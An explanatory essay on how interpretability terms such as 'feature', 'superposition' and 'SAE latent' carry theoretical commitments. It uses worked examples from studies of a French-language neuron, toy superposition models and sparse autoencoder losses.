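# Theoretical Commitments in the Vocabulary of Neural Network Interpretability

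## What researchers measure inside a network, and how a name can claim more

Neural network interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how these networks learn but not what they learn. So when training ends, nobody has a list of what the parts do. Researchers work it out afterwards by measuring the parts and interfering with them. They report what they find in a small set of terms, saying that a network has features, forms representations, or contains a circuit that carries out some task.

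The terms used in interpretability do not always match the complicated measurements behind them, and a term can imply more than researchers measured. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each stand for different quantities in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare.

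### The numbers inside

A neural network computes its outputs through many steps of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function (a common one turns negative totals into zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit to improve the outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the numbers the neurons compute change from one input to the next.

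A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. This list is a vector, so the activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry, often thousands in total. A direction is a line through this space, along which a researcher can measure an activation or shift it. For example, a layer with two neurons might produce the activation (3, 1). A researcher can measure it along the direction (0.6, 0.8) by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that lines up with one entry of the list.

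Most interpretability work now concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a running total, the residual stream, which is itself a vector. Every layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each part computes something from the stream as it stands and adds the result back in. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

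$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $h_0$ is the starting vector for each token, and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it. Whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the total that layer 20 receives, unless a layer in between adds its negative. Researchers can therefore ask what each part of the network contributed. Information can also remain in the stream without any later layer using it.

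### Reading and interfering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. To probe for French, they collect activations from texts labeled French or not French, train the classifier on them, and test it on new texts. High accuracy shows that something in the activations correlates with French, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may be only a correlate, and that later layers may never use the information.

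Ablation replaces part of a network's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input. Researchers usually call the last kind patching. They run the network on one text, store what a component produced, and insert it while the network processes a different text. For every kind of replacement, they compare a score before and after, usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

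In steering, researchers add a vector to an activation while the model runs, then look for a change in the output. In the toy layer above, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), and the measurement along the direction rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) instead gives (1.44, −1.08), and the measurement falls to zero. This subtraction is also ablation, but applied to a direction rather than to a whole component as before.

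Researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. An SAE latent is one entry in the resulting code.

### Three commitments in one sentence

All of these operations yield numbers: an accuracy, a change in loss, a shift in what the model writes. Then somebody has to describe the result, and might well say, "The model has a feature for French." (The field uses "feature" both for a property of the input and for the internal state that stands for it. In this sentence it means the internal state.)

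A theoretical commitment is something that must be true of the network for a word to apply to it as used. Someone who utters the sentence about French may take on up to three:

- **Existence:** there is something in the network that corresponds to French.
- **Uniqueness:** it is the only such thing.
- **Use:** the network's own computation depends on it.

As it happens, researchers have gone looking for exactly this feature, so there is evidence on each.

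The claim that a feature exists seems easy to establish. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examined seven language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers averaged activations over whole passages of European Parliament text, trained probes to predict the language, and found single neurons that were enough to predict it. They then recorded one such neuron's activation on every token to check that it was not detecting something narrower, such as French nouns. Its activation was high in French text and low elsewhere.

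The neuron responds mostly to French text, but it also responds to French names in non-French text and to other tokens with strong ties to France. According to the paper, proving that it responds only to French would require defining French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. Any random sample would miss a rare second trigger. A quick look at a neuron's strongest responses can also mislead. For another neuron in the smallest model, sixteen of the twenty strongest responses in a search of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning "Schönhe", but the neuron also responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven". The existence commitment therefore holds for French in the sense that something is there, but it is less certain that "French" is the right description of it.

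Uniqueness is easier to assume by accident. People start with "a feature" but soon say "the French feature", and treat removing it as removing the model's ability to handle French. When the researchers fixed one French neuron at zero in the 70-million-weight model, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, it rose by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one 12,000, so the effect was a fortieth as large in a model with roughly 44 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but this is about what one would expect if the larger network spread its handling of French over many more neurons.

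Work with sparse autoencoders provides similar evidence. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated several French latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B model and reported a synergistic effect. Ablating them together damaged French more than the separate ablations would suggest, with no such extra damage to other languages. This would be expected if the latents can compensate for one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) steered models by language using many latents across many layers, whereas earlier steering studies had typically used one latent in a middle layer. Barez and colleagues make the general point about models refusing requests. A direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure inside it that affects refusal, nor account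 for all of the model's refusal behaviour.

Testing the use commitment requires changing the network's activations, because a probe only reads them. The evidence for the French neuron is fairly good. When researchers fixed it at zero, the loss rose on French text and hardly changed on other text. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same pattern with SAE latents in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers ablated the top two latents for a language at each layer, the loss rose substantially for that language and negligibly for the others.

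English was the exception, since ablating its top two latents changed almost nothing at most layers. Llama surely uses the fact that a text is in English. *LangFIR* suggests that this information is mixed with general concepts and spread over many latents, so that two of them carry little of it. If so, the null result counts against uniqueness but not against use. An ablation tests both at once. If the loss barely moves, perhaps the network never relied on what was ablated, or perhaps something else took over, and the loss alone can't distinguish the two. The 0.2% in the larger Pythia model has the same ambiguity.

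"Removing" a neuron can also mean different things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* set neurons to zero, while *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), a study of neurons that respond to German, set them to their average value. Neither method simply turns a neuron off, because later layers process a zero like any other number, and an average is a middling signal that no longer depends on the text. The German study also distinguished a neuron's direct effect on the predicted token from its indirect effect through what later components compute. "The network uses it" can refer to either effect, but anyone who pictures later layers getting information about the language from the neuron is thinking of the indirect one.

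Steering fills part of the gap by showing what happens when a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations. But the added vector may disturb several things at once, so successful steering shows that the direction has influence, not that the model uses it without the intervention.

### Taking the name away

Concern about names that overstate what a program does is older than any of these experiments. In 1976, AI programs were largely hand-written, and programmers gave the parts names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. That year, the AI researcher Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead a lot of people, himself above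 all. Paine (2009), in a post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the fault as naming a thing after what you would like the program to do, and notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he criticized.

McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether he could still convince anyone, himself included, that G0034 did some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes a second version of the test. Some programs tried to record the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol HAPPINESS to a symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only the statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay goes further and scrambles every name. The HAPPINESS symbol contained nothing but its English spelling,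 so once the names are deleted, nobody can recover them by studying the program.

"The model has G0034" is uninformative until the speaker explains what G0034 is. The explanation would be roughly that G0034 is one neuron in a small Pythia model, and that its value is high on tokens in French text and low on most other tokens, with French names among the exceptions. When the neuron is fixed at zero, the model predicts French text about 8% worse by the usual score and other text about as well as before.

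The remaining record supports the claim of existence, apart from the question of French names, and much of the claim about use. It does not support uniqueness, because it contains nothing about what the other neurons do. It also does not show that the network treats G0034 *as a sign of French*, rather than as a number that happens to help with French text.

The neuron's label is also easier to recover from the evidence than HAPPINESS was. A stranger who reads French, given only the neuron's record of high and low values, would probably guess the label within minutes. The programmers McDermott described chose their names before there was anything to support them, while interpretability researchers usually choose theirs after a measurement, so some of the name can be recovered. The recovered name may be a little different, though. A stranger who had noticed the proper names might write down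 "French, or anything to do with France", and one who had only the 0.2% result from the largest model might reasonably doubt that the neuron did much at all.

The word "feature" in the sentence can be replaced in the same way as "French". If a speaker says the model has "a G0035 for French", the listener cannot tell whether the speaker means a neuron, a direction, an SAE latent or a property of the text. Putting "feature" back does not help much, since researchers use that word for all four.

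## What "feature" assumes

In DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith of the company's language model interpretability team sorts the uses of "feature" into three. The word can mean:

- a property of the input, as when being in English is a feature of a text;
- the pattern of activity a network uses to represent such a property, perhaps a neuron or a direction;
- an item that a discovery method turns up, such as an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

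A researcher can use all three senses of "feature" in one sentence, saying that a network represents a feature of the text with a feature in layer 32, which feature 3242 of the autoencoder captures well. Smith considers this sloppy at best. At worst, it assumes what needs to be shown, because when a dictionary entry and the network's own pattern share a name, people forget to check whether they match. For example, a researcher might ask whether the network has any localized representation of numbers and, if so, which layers it is in and how many dimensions it takes up. Whether any entry in a particular autoencoder describes that representation well is a separate question, since a network might have a good representation of numbers that no dictionary entry matches. Smith's team now calls the dictionary entries "latents" and keeps "feature" for the other two uses.

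The word "feature" still refers to two things. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), attributes the remaining confusion to overlooking a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. For a paper map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory.

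Williams points out that two of the field's best-known papers both use "feature" in the same two senses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses it for parts of the network, which "are connected by weights", but also describes neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses it for properties of the input, such as the color red, but also applies it to curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

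The two senses go with different research questions. Researchers studying content might ask whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, while those studying the vehicle might ask which layer the representation is in and whether it uses one neuron or a combination. The work on the French neuron dealt with both. The neuron also responds to French names, which helped settle its content. Removing a French neuron from the largest model had a weak effect, which suggested that other vehicles carry the same content.

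Contents also differ in kind. A network might represent an object (Paris), a property (being a capital) or a whole fact (that Paris is the capital of France). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes up David Chalmers's point that generic talk of features hides these differences. How a network would build the fact out of the object and the property is an open question, and it is hard even to ask if all three are just called "features".

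### From neurons to directions

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours looking at single neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They put forward three claims that they called deliberately speculative, the first being that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. (They had in mind Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two held up. The other, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.)

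"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that features correspond to directions, but nearly all its examples are single neurons, and it requires a lot of evidence before naming one. Its main example is a family of neurons that respond to curves. Images generated to excite such a neuron as much as possible show curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle, and artificial drawings of curves also excite it. As a photograph is slowly rotated, one neuron in the family stops responding and the next starts. The weights show how the network builds the neuron from simpler line and curve detectors, and later neurons for circles and spirals use it as an input. Finally, a curve detector built by setting the weights by hand behaves much like the original.

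This is better evidence than there is for the French neuron, and it covers use as well as existence, but the researchers could not rule out a rare second trigger.

Other neurons in the same network clearly had several triggers. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make networks hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible connections. The problem is worse in language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

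So researchers shifted their attention from neurons to directions in general. They also did this because single entries of the activation have no special status in some parts of a network. If a researcher rotated the residual stream and built the reverse rotation into the weights that read from it, every entry would change but the model would compute the same thing. Inside an MLP block the entries are special, because the block applies its fixed function to each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its entries.

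If features are neurons, a layer with 512 neurons has only 512 candidates, and a researcher can examine each one, whereas the same layer has infinitely many directions. Defining a feature as a direction is therefore much less specific than defining it as a neuron, until someone specifies which directions count.

### Three directions in a plane

Directions also allow a network to do something that single neurons do not. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition: a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, if the features' directions overlap a little. (In 2020 Olah and colleagues had used the word more loosely, for spreading one feature over many neurons.)

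The smallest interesting case has three properties, A, B and C, and a layer of two neurons. Let the three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network stores a property by adding its direction to the activation, and reads it by measuring the activation along that direction. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). The reading along $a$ is 1, and the readings along $b$ and $c$ are both −0.5. These unwanted readings are called interference. The network then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the same works for B alone and for C alone, so two numbers can store three properties.

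It goes less well when properties occur together. With A and B both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and after the ReLU the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network has the right properties at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is present. The full set of readings shows why:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

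Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix has no inverse and meets Elhage and colleagues' formal test for superposition. Storing properties this way helps only if they are sparse, meaning absent most of the time.

Both neurons in the example are also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one property. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 when B is present and −0.87 when C is present, and the first neuron's activation changes with all three properties.

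Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five properties into two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each gives a reading of about 0.31 for the other. Because that reading is positive, a ReLU doesn't remove it, and the error remains unless the network subtracts a constant first.

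A layer with many dimensions has far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Large language models could in principle store an enormous number of properties this way. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this, but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

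Polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition, though people often infer one from the other. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores only two properties, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions are at right angles, so the properties don't interfere with each other. There are also no more properties than dimensions, so this is not superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own. They add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable items even without superposition, and conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

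The hypothesis that a network has more features than dimensions is also hard to state, because counting features requires a definition of a single feature. In the toy networks the number of features is known, because the researchers put five properties in. Nobody has put a known number into a language model. Elhage and colleagues argue indirectly that language models have information about people of very modest prominence, and that there are presumably more such people than neurons. This is persuasive if each of those people has a feature of their own, but a model might also represent a person through many parts, none of them specific to that person. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more, while acknowledging that the true number is poorly understood.

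### What counts as one feature

Elhage and colleagues tried out three definitions, all of them on the content side, as properties of the input.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first considers defining a feature as any function of the input. This definition is too broad because it cannot distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also considers defining features as properties that people can understand. This definition fits the examples that got researchers interested, but it excludes any property that people don't understand. If AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, relies on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed, that regularity ought to count as a feature.

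"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines features as properties to which "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron". Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many vision models. Today's models represent some properties only in polysemantic neurons, and the hope is that a larger model would give each of these its own neuron. The paper calls this definition slightly circular and cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research revises its definitions along the way.

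The definition implies that each feature has its own neuron in any network above a certain size, but that size can differ between features, so there may be no size at which every feature has one. Elhage and colleagues expect even arbitrarily large networks to keep a large share of their features in superposition, because there may always be further, less important features to represent.

The definition also makes several assumptions. The input must already be divided into properties that neurons can represent, and different networks must arrive at the same division, or "reliably" has no meaning. The definition doesn't specify the large network's training data, though a network trained on chest X-rays would presumably dedicate its neurons to different properties than one trained on holiday photographs. Whether a direction in one network is a feature also depends on what happens in a different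 network, which may not exist. The paper that proposes the definition concedes that it doesn't help with features that are only hypothesized or seen in superposition, which is the usual case. A forum post titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, which received no replies, complains that the definition escapes human-centered bias but leaves open which things a large enough network would give a neuron to.

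Two definitions from 2026 start from the vehicle instead and go in opposite directions. Joshi and colleagues write that "a feature is simply a subspace", meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin of the space in which a researcher describes the activations. Showing that the subspace means anything requires separate evidence. They know that others use the word differently, some even for the components of a circuit.

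On this definition, saying "the model has a feature" makes almost no theoretical commitment. Any random direction is a feature, and so is the direction for "cat plus car". The commitments come from further claims, such as that the feature is interpretable or that the model uses it. Calling something a feature therefore doesn't assume what an experiment should establish. But the definition is too broad to state the superposition hypothesis. Even a plane contains infinitely many directions, so every layer with two or more neurons would have more features than dimensions, whatever the network had learned.

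Barez and colleagues assume much more. They define a feature, for a given concept, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of the concept. "Geometric structure" is broader than "subspace" because it includes curved shapes. "Causally relevant" means that anyone who calls something a feature is also claiming that the model uses it. A researcher with only a probe, however accurate, therefore cannot yet say that the model has a feature for French, because nobody has intervened to test causal relevance.

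This standard is demanding, and the survey does not always meet it. Its discussion of sparse autoencoders warns that many extracted features "may be non-causal or illusory", but under the survey's definition, something non-causal does not count as a feature. Elsewhere the survey uses "candidate feature" for a structure that researchers have identified and can manipulate, and that term would have been better here too.

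A commenter on Williams's essay anticipated this in 2024. The commenter thought the difference between features in the world and features in the model might be less confusing than the difference between two kinds of things researchers look for. Researchers use autoencoders to find things by their local statistics, and ablations to find things by their effect on the whole computation.

### Must a person be able to understand it?

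Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a feature must correspond to a human-interpretable concept. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognized across contexts. They add that concepts "need not admit a natural human description", and explain that interpretability is a property of some concepts, not a condition for being one. Yet they later say that they use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to "a human-interpretable concept". Their formal definition of a feature, which includes geometric structure and causal relevance, again refers to concepts without requiring them to be human-interpretable.

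Suppose a protein-design model has a direction that tracks a regularity no biologist can name, and that ablating the direction ruins the designs. The regularity is a concept. The direction is a feature under the formal definition but not under the sentence that introduces that definition. The formal definition is probably the intended one, since the paper also says that concepts without human names may matter to a model's computation and that researchers have neglected them.

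The slip matters because the survey states its larger hypotheses in terms of features and concepts. One of these is that a network holds more features than it has dimensions. If concepts without names count, this hypothesis covers everything the network has learned. If they don't, it covers only what people have words for, and whether it is true would depend partly on people's vocabulary.

### One meaning each

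Much work with sparse autoencoders also assumes that each direction a network uses stands for a single thing, and that a person can understand this thing without looking at the rest of the network. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption. It is separate from superposition, because a network could store thousands of properties along overlapping directions, as in the toy models, even if nobody could make sense of many of those directions.

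It is unclear, though, what counts as a single thing. Smith asks whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complicated than "dog". Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations affects behavior connected with each. On a strict reading, a good dog detector is polysemantic, because it would respond to both dogs and greyhounds, which are distinct concepts. The usual fix is to require that the concepts be unrelated, as cats and cars are, but then the classification depends on who judges what is related. For example, the French neuron has one meaning rather than two only if "anything to do with France" is allowed as a concept.

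Researchers' labels for SAE latents are a practical test of the assumption. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found no consistent way to tell from a latent's description whether it would behave as expected, and suggested that the examples in prominent demonstrations may not be typical. This is a reason to distrust the labels, but it is less direct evidence against the assumption, because a badly labeled latent may still have one meaning that nobody has described properly.

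### The catalogue

Smith uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the combination of monosemanticity and a strong linearity claim, that every representation in a network is a direction. If both are true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the network's whole computation.

Smith was unsure in 2024 that many researchers would defend this if asked plainly, but thought their plans often depended on it. The best example is the idea of making an AI system safe by listing all its features and checking the list. Elhage and colleagues discuss this idea and note that finding no "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite the right goal, because any model that represents the world will represent deception somewhere. They suggest aiming for a subtler result, such as showing that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. Both versions require a complete list of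 features.

Smith has several objections, which tell against different parts of the hypothesis.

A program that repeats a step ten times might keep count in a variable. The variable has one clear job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who recorded its values on thousands of inputs without seeing the code would probably not understand what it was for. If a network keeps such a counter along a direction, then the direction is real and the network uses it, but the usual way of labeling directions, by looking at the texts that activate them most, will fail. This is an objection to monosemanticity but not to superposition. A defender could answer that a language model does too little computation per token to need internal counters. Smith considers that a very strong claim to make without evidence.

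Another objection, borrowed from Wittgenstein, is that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the texts that activated them most, many of these latents appeared to stand for something narrower. Someone reading only those texts would have recorded the narrower meaning, which was not the one that mattered in the circuit. If a direction can have different roles in different computations, a catalogue with one meaning per entry has the wrong format, however many entries it has. Elhage and colleagues had assumed roughly the opposite. The property they considered most important, decomposability, is that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features.

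A larger dictionary may also be a worse one. A network might represent colored shapes by combining one of three colors with one of three shapes. Six entries would describe it, but a larger dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". All nine labels would be accurate, but the dictionary would no longer show that the network combines colors with shapes. Researchers have seen latents split into finer ones as dictionaries grow. Williams and colleagues point out that this is an anomaly only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. They find that assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, which describes the goal of much of the field as finding "the true, disentangled features". Williams and colleagues would rather judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and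 control, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

Smith came to think the most damaging objection was a regress. Suppose someone explains how a network recognizes Arabic by saying that it has an Arabic feature, meaning an internal state that stands for Arabic. Something must still determine when to switch that state on. If another state that stands for Arabic does this, the same question arises about that one. Eventually the explanation has to include some processing that detects Arabic without containing anything that already means "Arabic", and the catalogue of features has no entry for it. The catalogue would also list a state that checks for Arabic letters and one that is sensitive to grammar under the same name, "Arabic".

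The regress seems decisive against the idea that a catalogue of features alone describes the computation. It is weaker against the original picture of features plus the connections between them, provided that people can understand the connections too. Olah and colleagues explained curve detectors by way of simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Each step back reaches simpler contents, and the chain ends at the pixels. But most of that explanation is in the weights, which show how lines become curves, and a list of features leaves them out.

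### What would count against it?

Readers who replied to Smith mostly agreed with the criticism and worried about whether anyone could test the hypothesis. One pointed out that, with present methods, researchers cannot tell whether a network does not work with directions as the hypothesis says, or does but uses directions that stand for things people cannot interpret. Another asked what experiment could distinguish these possibilities even in principle, and suggested that the field first needed a definition of "feature" that does not rely on human interpretation.

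Smith thought evidence could separate them. If researchers found a structure that clearly had a function in the network's computation but did not break down into directions with separate functions, that would count against the hypothesis. Smith cited work on representations that need more than one dimension as a first case of this kind. A defender could always broaden the definition of "feature" to cover each new case, which Smith said is common, but the hypothesis would then no longer rule anything out.

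One exchange showed how far the hypothesis can be stretched. A reader proposed that the MLP blocks were a plain counterexample, because they transform activations nonlinearly. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. The toy models had encouraged people to see the blocks as working approximately on directions and to treat anything left over as noise. The reader then noted that the hypothesis, as stated, allows nonlinear mechanisms to act on the directions, and thought that it therefore does not claim very much.

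Smith later judged that the argument had been right but too timid, and that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. The regress was "likely always fatal" to any version that included monosemanticity. Smith regretted not having separated the versions more clearly, because it is easier to defend the version in which networks work mainly with directions, whether or not those directions mean anything to people. Smith remained skeptical of that version too. By then the field had largely moved away from the strong hypothesis. Researchers still used sparse autoencoders, but more as rough tools for exploring and debugging a model than as a way to find the variables it computes with.

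## What "latent" assumes

DeepMind adopted "SAE latent" in place of "SAE feature" in its report on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. The new term carries a large assumption, although it sounds like a neutral label for a dictionary entry. In statistics, a latent variable is usually a hidden cause.

### From hidden causes to dictionary entries

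In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind all the marks. Nobody could measure *g* directly, so Spearman inferred it from the correlations. In modern notation, a pupil's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If the scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the $e_i$ are independent, the model predicts that tests $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.56.

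A model like this can fit the correlations perfectly and still be wrong about *g*. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern appears if the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a large share of them. Any two tests then share some abilities, so their scores correlate even though no single quantity underlies them. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, summarizes a table of correlations. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould popularized the complaint that psychologists had turned this summary into a thing inside the head. He also stressed that analysts choose the axes. Louis Thurstone had rotated them and obtained several separate abilities instead of one dominant *g*, and both descriptions fit the data equally well.

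Machine learning researchers later used the word in a more modest sense. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. This layer might turn a picture of a face into a code of 50 numbers. Researchers call each number a latent, and the space of possible codes the latent space. Some designs, such as the variational autoencoder, include a statistical model in which hidden variables generate the pictures. In a plain autoencoder, the latents are just intermediate results that anyone can print out.

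An SAE latent is of this plain kind. A researcher computes it from the activation with a short formula, so it isn't hidden. It also doesn't cause the activation, since the network would produce the same activation if nobody had trained the SAE.

Strictly, "SAE latent" means only an entry in a trained sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines it as a learned feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". The term is neutral about whether the network uses the entry, as DeepMind wanted.

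It is less neutral about whether the entry was there before anyone looked. People say that an SAE "finds" or "recovers" latents, and the statistical sense of the word encourages them to. Many have also hoped that the entries would be what Leask and colleagues call canonical units: a set that is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains nothing that breaks down into smaller parts. (Statisticians have an older name for dictionary entries, "atoms", which is no better. One reader of DeepMind's post objected that SAE entries are not atomic, then conceded that atoms aren't very atomic either.)

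### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a language model on ordinary text and collect millions of activations from one layer. For each activation $x$, the SAE's encoder computes a code:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each latent. The encoder measures $x$ along that row, adds a constant, and turns a negative result into zero. A latent is active on $x$ if its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

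$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each latent, which is that latent's direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its number in the code, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

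The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the numbers in the code (their L1 norm), and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers hold every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the codes and lengthen the columns to compensate, lowering the penalty without making the codes sparser.

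The two-neuron layer stored the properties A, B and C along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use those directions, with the constants at zero. For A alone, the code is (1, 0, 0), the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, and the loss is $\lambda$. For A and B together, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of the true activation, and the loss is 0.25 + $\lambda$.

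Real dictionaries are far bigger. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Many recent SAEs also replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of nonzero entries in each code. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

The loss does not measure what the network does next with the activation. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well and equally sparsely, they have the same loss, even if later layers use the directions in only one of them.

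### Three colors and three shapes

Suppose the network that combines three colors with three shapes uses six perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for a blue square is blue + square. A dictionary of parts has those six directions, and a dictionary of compounds has nine. Each compound direction must also have length 1, so "blue square" is (blue + square)/√2, and its number in the code must be √2, about 1.41, to rebuild the activation.

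| Dictionary | Entries | Active latents per object | L1 cost per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Compounds | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Leask and colleagues use this example to show that compounds need fewer active latents. Compounds also have a lower L1 penalty. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on this penalty. It doesn't depend on how the network works, and would be the same even if later layers read color and shape separately and never used the pair.

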